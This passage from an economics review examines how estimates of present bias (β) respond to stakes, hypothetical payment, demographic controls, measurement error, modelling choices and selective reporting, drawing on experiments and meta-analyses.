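The required return is much lower at $100, and β hardly changes. If payments not made today cost $3 to collect, the required return should fall with the amount when the sooner payment is today, but rise very slightly in the postponed pair, where both payments carry the cost. It fell in both pairs, so collection costs cannot be the main cause of the magnitude effect. These costs were also minimal for the students, who were paid in class.

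When the students chose again in week 4, they were significantly less patient than they had planned to be at $10 (p < 0.001) but not at $100 (p = 0.07). This does not show that higher stakes reduce time inconsistency, because comparing the two p-values does not test whether the effects differ. The β from revision is similar at both stakes, 0.988 at $10 and 0.993 at $100.

Halevy's comparison has two weaknesses. Only about four students in each class of thirty were paid from the $100 lists, so the larger amount came with a smaller chance of payment. The $10 lists also stopped at $11, and 52 of the 117 students took every immediate payment on at least one of them, compared with 25 on the $100 lists. We don't know how much more those students would have wanted in return for waiting, so the comparison could miss some present bias.

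In *Magnitude Effect in Intertemporal Allocation Tasks*, Sun and Potters (2022) used convex time budgets, which let them estimate all three parameters at each amount. Each of 203 students at Tilburg University divided budgets worth €20 to €160 between two dates four weeks apart. For 94 of them the sooner date was today, and for the other 109 it was four weeks away. These are the estimates for the smallest, middle and largest budgets, with standard errors in brackets:

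| Budget | β | δ per four weeks | Annual discount rate (continuous) | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €20 | 0.989 (0.021) | 0.948 (0.016) | 69.6% | 0.928 (0.007) |
| €60 | 0.986 (0.018) | 0.971 (0.012) | 38.4% | 0.952 (0.005) |
| €160 | 0.986 (0.020) | 0.982 (0.012) | 23.7% | 0.968 (0.003) |

When stakes rise from €20 to €160, δ rises by 0.035 (standard error 0.010) and utility becomes closer to linear. β falls by 0.003 (standard error 0.013), so a change of more than about 0.03 is unlikely. The magnitude effect is also about the same whether or not the sooner payment comes today. Sun and Potters conclude that whatever causes present bias does not cause the magnitude effect.

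This is good evidence that the discount rate can change a lot while β stays the same. But we can't learn much from it about how present bias responds to stakes, because these students showed no present bias at any amount. They received their money by bank transfer, sometimes a day late, so the delay may have hidden any present bias, as in Nairobi.

Andersen and colleagues tested larger sums in Denmark. They offered 89 adults a sooner payment of 1,500 kroner (about $300) and another 109 adults 3,000 kroner, with a one-in-ten chance of being paid. After they allowed for curved utility and differences between people, the mean annual discount rate was 13.6% for the smaller amount and 11.9% for the larger, while the medians were 7.7% and 8.0%. (The draft's conclusion instead gives means of 11.3% and 7.9%, and medians of 4.2% and 3.5%.) They call the effect statistically but not economically significant.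 But doubling a $300 payment is a mild test, and the effect also faded in Tilburg as the budgets grew.

The model has a single discount rate and no β, so the main result can't show whether people are present-biased. But the same people also made choices with the sooner payment 30 days away, and present bias should have made them more patient in those choices. The mean rates with the delay were 15.1% and 14.2%, slightly higher than without it. In a 2011 draft, Andersen and colleagues reported that the magnitude effect disappeared once they included the delayed choices, but the effect remains in the 2013 version. A difference of one or two percentage points evidently depends on the details of the estimation.

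### Stakes in a regression

Many studies already contain choices over different amounts, and the researcher simply adds the amount to the regression. Let w be the sooner amount divided by the later one at the point of indifference, and k the delay in months. I is 1 if the sooner date is today, and H is 1 for the larger amount. A regression that can test β is

ln w = k · (ln δ + d·H) + I · (ln β + b·H).

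Here d is the magnitude effect and b is the change in ln β. A b of zero means that β is the same at both amounts. The more common version has a stake dummy on the level of patience:

ln w = k · ln δ + I · ln β + c·H.

The second regression forces β to be the same at both amounts. Fitted to the four answers of the subject with the $3 collection cost, two at each amount, it gives a β of 0.96 and a c of 0.024. By these estimates, the subject seems to have moderate present bias and to be a little more patient about large sums. The first regression instead gives a β of 0.93 at $50 and 0.993 at $500.

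Leaving H out of the second regression also gives a β of 0.96. Half of the choices at each amount include a payment today, so H and I are uncorrelated, and adding one cannot change the coefficient on the other. In a balanced design like this, β therefore "survives controlling for stakes" whatever participants choose. Letting δ but not β vary with the amount has the same defect here. With convex budgets, α should be free to vary as well, since it did in Tilburg.

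### Affordable amounts and statistical power

The interaction b is a difference between differences, so it is harder to estimate than β. Suppose individual estimates of β have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, the false β caused by the $3 cost. Comparing $50 with $500 would take about 40 people in each group. Comparing $300 with $600, as in Denmark, would take nearly 5,000, because the estimated β is 0.989 at $300 and rises only to 0.994 at $600.

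Paying 40 people around $450 each costs about $18,000. Using smaller amounts is cheaper, and with a later payment of $10, the $3 cost gives a β of 0.67, much further from 0.93 than 0.993 is. Very small amounts have their own problems, as the rounding in Benhabib and colleagues' data suggests, although a price list with amounts in cents avoids the rounding. Asking the same people about both amounts also saves money, because stable differences between people cancel, but subjects may copy their answers from one list to the next.

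Experimenters usually save money by paying only some of the subjects. Sun and Potters paid one in ten for their decisions, so 22 of the 203 students received money for them, €69 on average. It is a separate question whether people choose the same way when payment is that unlikely, and experimenters have tested this alongside hypothetical payment.

### Real and hypothetical rewards

Subjects don't have to collect hypothetical payments or trust the experimenter to send them. If collection costs or distrust caused a low estimate of β, the estimate should rise when payments are hypothetical. If careless answers to unpaid questions caused it, the estimate should rise when the money is real. The first prediction relies on subjects imagining a payment that is certain to arrive, but some may imagine an ordinary promise that could be broken.

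Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, randomly assigned people to full payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or none. Their subjects chose between today and one month away, and between one month and seven months away. The laboratory sample was 119 students in Seville, with a sooner payment of €10. The field sample was 721 adults in northern Nigeria, with a sooner payment of 400 naira, a little over a third of a day's wage. The table shows the differences from full payment, with standard errors in brackets:

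| Sample and parameter | Mean with full payment | Hypothetical payment | One-in-ten payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seville, β | 0.84 | −0.003 (0.022) | −0.037 (0.023) |
| Seville, δ per month | 0.94 | 0.000 (0.004) | −0.003 (0.005) |
| Nigeria, β | 0.74 | −0.003 (0.013) | −0.002 (0.013) |
| Nigeria, δ per month | 0.93 | +0.003 (0.002) | +0.005 (0.002) |

In Seville, a €1 cost of collecting later payments should have lowered β in the paid group by nearly a tenth, and the data rule out a gap that large. A 5% doubt about payment is harder to rule out, because it would have lowered β by about 0.04, which is at the edge of the 95% confidence interval.

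The Nigerian interval is narrower, but the price list was too short for many of these subjects. It offered a return of up to 60% for waiting a month, yet 65% of them took the sooner payment in every row. On the list with the longer delay, 80% did. For someone who takes the sooner payment throughout both lists, the estimate of β comes from the end of the list and would be the same with or without payment.

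Brañas-Garza and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to check whether the effect was small enough to ignore. Their threshold was 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.03 for β in Seville and 0.04 in Nigeria. By that standard, paid and hypothetical estimates of β were equivalent in both places. But a 5% payment risk would also shift β by 0.04, so a researcher worried about payment risk needs a stricter threshold.

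Hypothetical payment made long-run answers noisier in Nigeria. The standard deviation of δ was about 21% higher, so a study would need a sample almost 50% larger to reach the same precision. The noise in β did not increase.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues recommend hypothetical payment over the one-in-ten draw, which raised δ in Nigeria and increased its spread. Their recommendation seems too strong, because the rise was half a percentage point, the Seville estimates are in the opposite direction, and Andersen and colleagues report no significant difference in Denmark across chances of payment from 10% to 100%.

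The third sample, 637 people recruited online in Spain, had no fully paid group, so it allows only a comparison between hypothetical and one-in-ten payment. People who played other games before answering the questions about delay were more patient, especially over the short term, whether or not those games paid money. This suggests that the order of tasks can affect estimates of patience.

Earlier evidence on hypothetical payment is mostly about overall patience, and Cohen and colleagues find little sign of systematic differences between real and hypothetical payment. In one study, individuals' discount rates from paid and hypothetical choices had a correlation of 0.92. But most of the experiments had between 20 and 40 subjects, and one had six. The largest, which covered 449 people in rural Uganda and six different goods, also found no significant effect. Coller and Williams found that real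 payment raised the required return in the raw data but lowered it in the regressions, probably because they randomised whole sessions instead of individuals.

Researchers often use hypothetical payments to ask about sums too large for them to pay. If they compare choices over a real $50 with choices over a hypothetical $5,000, a difference in β could come from the amount or from whether the payment is real. To separate the two, they also need a group that answers hypothetical questions about $50.

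## What a check on demographics can show

Researchers often report that an estimate of β survives controls for age, sex, income and education. Suppose many people name their sooner amounts for the two pairs in the running example. As before, w is the sooner amount divided by the later $50, and I is 1 if the sooner date is today. The researcher then compares two regressions:

ln w = ln δ + I · ln β

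ln w = ln δ + I · ln β + a · age + s · sex + e · education

Both pairs involve a one-month wait, so ln δ is just the constant. The estimate of ln β is the average gap between a person's two answers, and nobody's age or schooling changes between one list and the next. Take a sample of two:

| Subject | Today or in 1 month | In 1 month or in 2 | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 30 | $40 | $44 | 0.91 |
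| Aged 60 | $45 | $45 | 1.00 |

The regression gives a β of 0.953 with or without age. Adding age shows only that the older subject's amounts are about 7% higher on average. The estimate of β also stays the same with any number of subjects and any personal characteristic, as long as everyone answers both lists. Standard errors clustered by person don't change either, apart from a small correction for the number of variables.

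An estimate of present bias that came from a confound would be just as stable when demographic controls are added as one that came from real present bias. If nobody has present bias but everyone sees a 5% risk that later payments never come, the estimate of β is 0.95 with or without the controls. Collection costs, a shortage of cash this week and practice gained from the first choice list also change the gap between a person's two answers, and controls for age or education do not change that gap.

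A more useful regression multiplies I by the characteristic, so that β can differ between groups. This helps most if the characteristic directly measures the suspected confound. For example, if distrust of the experimenter lowers the estimated β, the estimate should be lowest among people who say they don't trust the experimenter, but it is unclear how it should differ between men and women. Even if the estimate is lowest among distrustful people, they might also be more present-biased, which would lower it too.

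With such interactions, the reported β can change simply because it now applies to a person whose covariates are all zero. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, offered low-income clients of a free tax-preparation site in Boston 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner. They collected 1,446 sets of consistent answers in 2007 and 2008. Their estimate of β for 2007 is 0.712 without covariates and 0.690 when β can vary with income, age and number of dependents. The second estimate is for a person with no income, no dependents and an age of zero. At the sample's average income and age, the same coefficients give about 0.70.

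### When controls can change the average

The cancellation fails if different people answer the two lists, as in the Tilburg experiment on stakes. If older people's amounts are 7% higher in such a study, and older people make up 40% of the group whose sooner date is today but 60% of the other group, the estimated β is 0.986 even when nobody has present bias. Controlling for age removes this error. Random assignment makes large imbalances unlikely, but they can still arise if some subjects skip one of the lists.

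Controls can also help when the researcher estimates β from the curve using pooled data. Pooling a patient and an impatient exponential discounter can produce a β below 1, but if the impatient one is young and the patient one old, letting δ vary with age brings β back to 1. This works only to the extent that demographics predict patience, and they usually predict it weakly. In Boston, 23.4% of the sample never chose a later payment and 16.3% never chose a sooner one. Meier and Sprenger's model has a parameter for random error, which also absorbs differences between people that the model leaves out. Adding income, age and dependents lowered this parameter only from 0.591 to 0.573, so most of those differences remained.

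Because that model is non-linear, adding covariates can also change the estimate of β even if everyone answered every question. If every delay lasts a month, unmodelled differences in patience mainly make choices look more random. But a difference in ln δ counts six times as much over six months as over one, so when delays vary, the misfit depends on the length of the delay and some of it can be attributed to β.

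### Who stays in the sample

Suppose β is 0.95 among graduates and 0.80 among everyone else. The average β is then 0.92 in a sample with 80% graduates, but 0.83 in a population with 20% graduates. Adding a graduate dummy to the regression leaves the estimate at 0.92. To get 0.83, the researcher has to estimate β separately for the two groups and weight the estimates by each group's share of the population.

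Weights can correct only for characteristics that the researcher has measured. Of the 796 people with consistent answers in Boston in 2007, 203 came back and answered consistently again in 2008. Their β in 2007 was 0.792, against 0.683 for the rest, so a study of returning clients alone would have found less present bias. The returnees earned about $4,800 more and were four years older. Meier and Sprenger's full-sample coefficients imply that the extra income would raise β by 0.025 and the extra age would lower it by 0.009. Reweighting by income and age would therefore close less than a fifth of the gap.

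Dropping inconsistent subjects changes the sample too. On about 14% of the Boston answer sheets, the subject switched back and forth within a list. When Meier and Sprenger put these people back, using the first switch in each list, β rose from 0.712 to 0.756. The rise might mean that inconsistent people are less present-biased. But the first-switch rule could also have produced it, because the sooner amounts ran from high to low, and with that order the rule tends to raise the curve's β.

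### Comparing groups and countries

Demographics are indispensable when the question is whether one group differs from another. Most of the large studies, however, compare patience and not β.

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, interviewed a representative sample of German adults at home. According to the 2009 working paper, the sample had 1,012 people, 500 of whom made paid choices between money now and money in a year. Subjects also took two 90-second tests, one matching symbols to digits and the other naming as many animals as they could. Those with higher scores were more patient, and the relationship held after Dohmen and colleagues controlled for education, income and liquidity constraints.

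These controls matter because the comparison is between people, so their other differences don't cancel out. But every choice included an immediate payment, so the answers identify only the product βδ¹². If that product is 10% lower in one group than in another, the cause could be a β of 0.90 instead of 1, or a monthly δ that is 0.9% lower. Some of the difference might also be choice error, if people with low scores are more likely to answer near the middle of a list. Dohmen and colleagues checked for confusion about the incentives and for arbitrage, but someone can understand the incentives and still find a year's delay hard to value.

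The Global Preference Survey, which is much larger, has the same limitation. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured patience among about 80,000 people in 76 countries by combining hypothetical choices between money today and money in a year with people's ratings of their own willingness to wait. National rankings of patience seem to reflect both β and δ. *Universal time preference* combines international data into a patience index for each country. One version of the index correlates at 0.69 with β and 0.61 with δ across 53 countries, and another at 0.45 and 0.34.

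Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for five anomalies in choices over time, including present bias, the magnitude effect, subadditive discounting and a tendency to discount gains more than losses. They found the anomalies in every country, at rates that did not differ significantly for lower-income groups, although inequality and wider financial circumstances were related to choices. A count of anomalies does not measure β, because someone with a β of 0.8 who otherwise follows the standard model shows one anomaly, while someone with a β of 1 who finds the questions difficult may show several. Rich and poor groups could therefore have equal counts but different values of β.

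The Boston study estimates β by group. β was 0.052 higher for each additional $10,000 of income and about 0.02 lower for each decade of age. Meier and Sprenger note that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen also found wealthier people more patient, but found virtually no relationship between present bias and demographics. Income is also hard to interpret here, because poorer people are more often short of cash.

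### The same people a year later

Meier and Sprenger calculated β and δ twice for each of the 203 people who took part in both years. The correlation between the two years was 0.364 for β and 0.246 for δ. For about 40% of people, the two estimates of β were within 0.05 of each other. Changes in income, employment, family size and tax refunds explained very little of the instability, so most of it looks like error. In a simulation with unchanging preferences and an amount of error closer to that in other studies, the year-to-year correlation of individual choices was 0.452, compared with 0.464 in the actual data.

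*Measuring time and risk preferences* reports more favorable results, with high reliability and remarkable stability for its two choice tasks. These results are for discount rates and do not extend to β, which depends on the difference between two answers and so is affected by the errors in both.

Repeated answers can also give the same β without showing present bias. Meier and Sprenger calculated each person's parameters from three lists by fitting the quasi-hyperbolic equation, in logarithms, to the sooner amounts at the switching points. The lists compared today with one month, today with six months, and six months with seven. For people who always took the sooner payment, they used the lowest sooner amount on each list, which was $22 for the one-month delays and $14 for the six-month delay. These amounts give a β of 0.58 and a δ of 0.87, but someone with no present bias and a monthly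 δ of 0.40 would also take every sooner payment. The low β comes entirely from where the lists end, so people who take every sooner payment again the next year get the same β.

A persistent confound would also make β look stable. The subjects were poor, and in 2007 they were filing for federal refunds that averaged over $1,200. People who need cash until the refund arrives may look present-biased, and may do so again when they return a year later. A high correlation between years is consistent with either this confound or a stable β, but changes in the refund provide a rough test. If a larger pending refund makes money scarcer today relative to later, β should fall when the refund grows. A refund $1,000 larger than the previous year's was associated with a β 0.015 lower (standard error 0.016), so the effect, if any, is probably small.

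### Measurement error in regressions on debt

The noise in individual estimates matters a great deal when β is used to explain something else. Suppose that a β lower by 0.1 really raises a person's credit card debt by $500, and that β is measured with random error. The regression then finds only $500 times the reliability of the measure, which is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people. If true β did not change over the year in Boston, its reliability there was 0.364, and the regression would find $182. (If some people's β did change, reliability within a given year was higher and the shrinkage is less severe.)

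Adding controls shrinks the estimate further. If demographics explain 10% of the variation in measured β, all of it through true β, the reliability of the remaining variation is (0.364 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.29. The estimate falls from $182 to $147, even though the controls have no direct effect on debt. A researcher could easily mistake this fall for evidence of confounding.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, offer a remedy that requires two measures of the same thing, b₁ and b₂. Regressing debt on b₂ gives $182 for each 0.1 of β, and regressing b₁ on b₂ gives 0.364. Dividing the first result by the second recovers the $500. This is an instrumental-variables estimate, with b₂ as the instrument for b₁. The choice of instrument is arbitrary, so the method uses both arrangements and combines them. Gillen and colleagues applied their techniques to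 repeated paid surveys of Caltech students and replicated three classic experiments, whose results changed substantially.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Subjects who always take the sooner payment get a β of 0.58 both times, so the method treats this error as a real difference between people. It does the same with errors caused by lasting distrust of the experimenter. Repeating a measure to estimate its noise therefore doesn't test whether it measures present bias.

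### Omitted causes and controls that are consequences

Controls can remove a real confound in a regression that explains debt, unlike in the regression for average β. For example, the controls for income and credit constraints in Meier and Sprenger's credit card study help rule out a shortage of cash as the reason present-biased people borrow more.

How much bias a control removes depends on how well it measures the confound. Suppose β has no effect on debt, but debt rises by $1,000 for each standard deviation of cash shortage, and the correlation between cash shortage and measured β is −0.4. Without controls, a measured β one standard deviation lower appears to add $400 of debt. Controlling for a perfect measure of cash shortage would reduce this false effect to zero. If half of the measure's variance is noise, $217 remains, which is more than half of the false effect. Duplicate measures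 of cash shortage help here too, because researchers can apply the same correction to the control.

*Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) recommends using the noisy variable as the outcome in the regression. In the example, the researcher would regress measured cash shortage on β. Random noise in an outcome makes the slope less precise but does not bias it, so the regression recovers the full relationship of −0.4 standard deviations, which is a sign that β might be a proxy for a lack of cash.

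But a relationship between β and income does not show which caused the other. Present-biased people may leave school earlier and earn less as a result. If a β lower by 0.1 adds $300 of debt directly and another $200 through lower earnings, a regression that controls for income gives the $300 difference between two people with the same income, which understates the total effect of $500. The regression may misestimate even the direct effect, because among people who earn the same, those with a low β must have had something else in their favour, perhaps ability, which could also affect their debt.

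Credit constraints can also be partly a consequence of present bias, since lenders restrict people who have borrowed heavily in the past. The estimated link between present bias and card debt in Meier and Sprenger's study could therefore be too weak, because β is measured with noise and some controls are partly consequences of present bias. It could also be too strong, because the controls are measured with noise. The link remains after adding the controls, which makes a purely demographic explanation less likely but does not establish how large the link is.

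### How far a stable coefficient can be trusted

Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows that when a coefficient hardly moves after researchers add controls, what they can infer about the controls they lack depends on how much of the outcome the added ones explain. Researchers often infer that the missing controls would hardly move the coefficient either, but useless controls would also leave it unchanged.

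Let c₀ and c₁ be the coefficients without and with controls, and R₀ and R₁ the shares of the variation in debt that the two regressions explain. Rₘₐₓ is the share that a regression with all the omitted causes would explain. If those causes are as closely related to β as the observed controls are, the corrected coefficient is approximately

c₁ − (c₀ − c₁) · (Rₘₐₓ − R₁)/(R₁ − R₀).

(Oster's full estimator also uses the variances of the outcome and the explanatory variable.) Suppose a β lower by 0.1 goes with $400 more debt without controls and $360 more with them, which looks reassuringly stable, and that R₀ is 0.02. The corrected effect could be any of these:

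| R₁ | Rₘₐₓ | Corrected effect on debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.156 | $346 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | $208 |
| 0.03 | 0.039 | $324 |
| 0.03 | 0.156 | −$144 |

Nobody knows Rₘₐₓ. In the 2016 version of the article, Oster suggests using 1.3 times R₁, as in the rows with $346 and $324, because at least 90% of a sample of results from randomised studies meet that standard. About 45% of the non-randomised results she examined do. But the rule is lenient when the controls are poor. If R₁ is 0.03, it assumes that all the omitted causes together would explain less than one more percentage point of the variance.

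The correction adjusts for omitted variables but not for noise in β. In the earlier example, where measurement error alone reduced the estimate from $182 to $147, applying the formula would reduce the estimate further, as if omitted variables had caused the drop. The correction also cannot strengthen the check on average β. When everyone answers both lists, c₀ and c₁ are identical, so the corrected β equals the original for every Rₘₐₓ, even when the whole estimate comes from doubts about payment.

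## Modelling choices, selective reporting and the published estimates

Besides whether to control for income, analysts make other decisions after collecting the data. In a meta-analysis of studies that used convex time budgets, Imai and colleagues counted how researchers made some of them. Researchers used a power function for utility, such as x^α, for 183 of the 227 estimates of β and an exponential function for 15. They set background consumption at zero for 134 estimates and at another fixed amount for 70, and estimated it from participants' choices for 23. They used a Tobit regression, which allows for corner allocations, for 107 estimates, least squares for 62 and a multinomial logit for 25.

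The analyst also has to decide whom to exclude, and whether to fit one β to everybody or take the median of individual estimates. With two utility functions, three treatments of background consumption, three estimation methods, two exclusion rules and either pooled or individual estimation, there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 possible estimates of β from the same answers.

That count assumes the quasi-hyperbolic model. If a person instead discounts hyperbolically, the estimated β depends on the delays the researcher uses, so it is not a fixed trait of that person. For example, if the person gives a reward t months away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.15t), the estimated β is 0.98 with delays of one and two months, and 0.94 with delays of one and twelve months.

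The next table shows how far β moved in six studies when the researchers changed only the analysis.

| Data | What changed | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego students, convex budgets over money | Background consumption, allowance for corners | 1.004 to 1.026 |
| Nairobi adults paid at once, convex budgets over money | Background consumption | 0.902 to 0.924 |
| Oregon students, price lists over lottery tickets | Error model | 0.971 to 0.978 |
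| Boston tax-site clients, price lists over money | Whether to keep people who switch back and forth | 0.712 to 0.756 |
| Online workers, baseline group, effort | Which groups help to estimate δ and the cost of effort | 0.895 to 1.009 |
| Guiyang students, money | Logit or least squares | 0.66 to 0.85 |

In Nairobi, background consumption changed the estimate of β by only 0.02, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues changed it by 0.07 to 0.08 by delaying payment a few hours. The choice of error model made almost no difference in Oregon but changed the estimate by 0.19 in Guiyang. The standard errors of the two Guiyang estimates, 0.04 and 0.02, don't reflect this gap because they measure only the sampling error within each model.

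### Reporting more than one estimate

A specification curve shows the estimates of β from every defensible combination of modelling choices. The researcher sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether the low estimates have a choice in common, such as the logit. The share of estimates below 1 means little by itself, because it depends on which choices the researcher listed. Adding ten more values for background consumption, for example, would fill the curve with near-duplicates and make the result look more robust.

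On a price list without background consumption, the assumed α affects how far the estimate of β is from 1, but not whether it is above or below 1. The estimates in a specification curve that varies only α will therefore all fall on the same side of 1, whatever the subjects chose.

Pre-registration helps stop researchers from choosing among the 72 by their results. A plan filed before the data come in should name the main specification, the exclusion rule and the comparison that identifies β, since the discount curve and the front-end delay can give different estimates. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they report both versions, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the change. Reddinger, for example, halved the estimated β for subjects whose choices were certain to count by estimating δ and effort costs from the baseline group alone.

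Another check is to fit the model to some of the choices and predict the rest. If β adds anything, the model should predict better with β estimated than with β fixed at 1. Holding out random rows of a price list is a weak test, because whatever lowered β in the fitted rows probably affected the held-out rows too. A stricter test is to hold out a whole type of comparison. The Oregon estimates would have failed that test, because their β came mostly from the shape of the discount curve and overstated the effect of making the earlier drawing immediate.

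Statistical software tests coefficients against zero by default, which is right for ln β, but β itself should be tested against 1. The standard error must also allow for correlation between the same person's answers. Suppose 100 people each provide 20 estimates of β. The standard deviation of their true values is 0.15, and each estimate has a further error with a standard deviation of 0.20. Treating the 2,000 estimates as independent gives a standard error of 0.006, so an average β of 0.98 looks highly significant (p < 0.001). Clustering by subject gives a standard error of 0.016 and a p-value of 0.20. Asking each person more questions would barely reduce the clustered standard error, because most of the uncertainty comes from which people were sampled.

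### Why agreement between specifications proves little

Suppose all 72 estimates are close to 0.95, each with a standard error of 0.02. If they were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.02/√72, or 0.002. But they all come from the same answers. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the average is

0.02 × √(0.9 + 0.1/72) = 0.019.

Running 72 specifications in place of one therefore adds about as much precision as an 11% larger sample.

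That calculation covers only sampling error. Suppose subjects have no present bias and an α of 0.8, but believe that any delayed payment has a 5% chance of never arriving. On a price list with cash today, an analyst who assumes linear utility will estimate a β of 0.95^(1/0.8), or 0.94. The estimate is 0.95 with the correct α and 0.97 with an α of 0.5. All three are below 1 and so wrongly indicate present bias. Trimming the sample or switching from least squares to a logit won't correct this, because the doubt about payment affects the choices themselves. To detect that doubt, the researcher has to change something it depends on, such as who guarantees the payment.

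### The average in convex-budget studies

The same difficulties arise when economists combine whole studies. Imai and colleagues found 67 articles that used convex budgets, 28 of which reported a total of 220 estimates of β with standard errors. About 77% of the estimates they collected are below 1. The median article reported three estimates, but two studies reported more than thirty each, so Imai and colleagues clustered their standard errors by study. They also dropped three estimates, each of which would have moved the average by at least its standard error. The table gives the averages from their 2019 working paper, for 193 estimates about money and 24 about effort, with standard errors in brackets.

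| Method | Money | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average weighted by precision alone | 0.994 (0.002) | 0.907 (0.024) |
| Average allowing true β to vary | 0.976 (0.015) | 0.880 (0.021) |
| Corrected with a funnel regression | 1.000 (0.003) | 0.993 (0.026) |
| Corrected with a selection model | 0.987 (0.051) | 0.904 (0.016) |
| Corrected by using the most precise estimates | 0.991 (0.003) | 0.927 (0.025) |

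The first two rows differ because they weight the studies differently. Suppose one study finds a β of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.005 and another finds 0.85 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting by precision alone gives the first study a hundred times the weight of the second, and the average is 0.989. This makes sense if both studies estimate the same β. But if true β varies between populations with a standard deviation of 0.10, even a perfectly precise study describes only its own population. The weights are then nearly equal, and the average is 0.93. Since β clearly varies, the second row is the better summary of what these studies found. Its estimate for money is not significantly different from 1 (p = 0.13).

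Payment timing affected estimates of β more than econometric choices did. Among the money studies, β was 0.03 to 0.05 higher when the "immediate" payment was due within the day rather than by the end of the experiment, and the difference was significant in five of six regressions. Using Tobit instead of least squares raised β by at most 0.02, and the treatment of background consumption changed it by at most 0.005. Imai and colleagues conclude that the econometric strategy "makes little difference". That is fair for these convex-budget studies of money, but the Guiyang estimates show that it isn't true in general.

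The regressions also included variables for whether a study guarded against two of the confounds. Studies that made sooner and later payments equally easy to collect had a β that was 0.05 higher in one regression and 0.11 higher in another, as one would expect if the trouble of collecting payments can look like present bias. Studies that tried to reassure subjects about payment had a slightly lower β, the opposite of what one would expect if distrust had the same effect. But there were only 20 money studies, and they differed in many other ways, so both results are weak evidence.

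### Missing results

Suppose that the true β is 1 and that researchers don't publish any estimate above 1, because a bias toward the future looks like a mistake. The published estimates will then average 0.96 in studies with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.992 in studies with a standard error of 0.01. A plot of estimates against their precision, which should look like a symmetrical funnel, will lack most of one side.

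The funnel test looks for this pattern with a regression:

reported β = a + b × standard error.

Without selective reporting, b should be zero. The intercept, a, is the estimate expected from a perfectly precise study, so it serves as a corrected average. Imai and colleagues found a b of −1.32 for money (standard error 0.73) and −2.06 for effort (0.44). They write that they cannot reject a slope of zero, but their p-values are 0.03 for all rewards together and 0.002 for effort. In the published version, they describe the selective reporting as modest and add that correcting for it weakens the difference between money and other rewards.

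How much the difference between money and effort weakens depends on the correction. The working paper summarises the corrected values as "close to one for money and lower, 0.90-0.93, for effort", which matches the last two rows of the table. Of the two methods in those rows, the selection model reweights results by how often different levels of significance get reported, and the other averages a subset of the most precise estimates. The funnel regression leaves almost no present bias for effort. However, the meta-analysis is itself sensitive to specification, since the corrected β for effort is 0.932 and significantly below 1 if the regression uses the square of the standard error.

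The estimate of 0.993 is open to doubt. If true β were 1, hiding every estimate above 1 would produce a slope of only −0.80. To get a slope near −2, researchers would have to report almost nothing except estimates significantly below 1, which implies more than thirty unreported results for each reported one, or extensive searching among specifications. The slope can also be steep without selective reporting if stronger present bias comes with noisier estimates, as it did across the four groups in Reddinger's experiment, all of which were reported. With only nine effort studies, it's hard to tell how much of the slope comes from selective reporting.

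### Other methods and other rewards

Restricting the search to convex budgets leaves out the price lists that produced most of the early evidence. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, pre-registered a search for estimates of β from any method. They screened 2,351 papers and kept 62, which gave 81 estimates. Half of these came from price lists and 28% from convex budgets. Where a paper reported several estimates from one dataset, they kept only the main one. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, extends the work to 86 studies. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

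| Meta-analysis | Correction | Money | Other rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imai and colleagues, 2019 version | None | 0.976 [0.95, 1.01] | 0.880 [0.84, 0.92] |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | None | 0.82 [0.74, 0.90] | 0.66 [0.51, 0.85] |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | For selective reporting | 0.87 [0.82, 0.92] | No sign of selective reporting |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | For selective reporting | 0.938 [0.905, 0.972] | 0.750 [0.643, 0.857], no sign of selective reporting |

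Most of the gap for money comes from which studies the researchers included. When Cheung and colleagues averaged only the convex-budget estimates in their 2021 data, they got a β of 0.98, close to the 0.95 to 0.97 they quote from Imai and colleagues' published article. This does not prove that convex budgets themselves raise β, because the difference from price lists was no longer significant once Cheung and colleagues controlled for subjects, payment methods and estimation techniques, which tend to go together. For example, studies of the general adult population found more present bias than studies of students. The valuation errors and pooling that distort the discount curve may also lower price-list estimates.

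In the averages for other rewards, all 24 of Imai and colleagues' estimates are about effort, while the 13 in the 2021 data also include food, health and environmental outcomes. In the 2025 version, Cheung and colleagues find that present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption, so a sample of only effort studies should have an average β above 0.75.

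In 2021, Cheung and colleagues used a different correction, trim-and-fill. It removes the estimates that make the funnel lopsided, finds the centre of the rest, then restores the removed estimates and adds invented mirror images of them on the other side. This raised β for money from 0.82 to 0.87. Like the funnel regression, trim-and-fill is based on the assumption that the funnel is lopsided because results are missing, but it could also be lopsided because noisier studies had more present-biased subjects.

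Collecting the missing results would have been a more direct check. Cheung and colleagues found 42 papers that did not report a β but whose data could have yielded one. They wrote to every paper's authors but received data for only three papers.

With so few studies, it is hard to explain reliably why their estimates differ. In Imai and colleagues' regressions, β for money was 0.07 to 0.09 higher in the field than in the laboratory. Cheung and colleagues, however, found lower values in schools and workplaces than in laboratories. They also estimate that nearly all the variation between the money studies reflects real differences rather than sampling error. An average of 0.94 therefore depends on the mix of subjects and methods in these studies and may not apply to any particular group.

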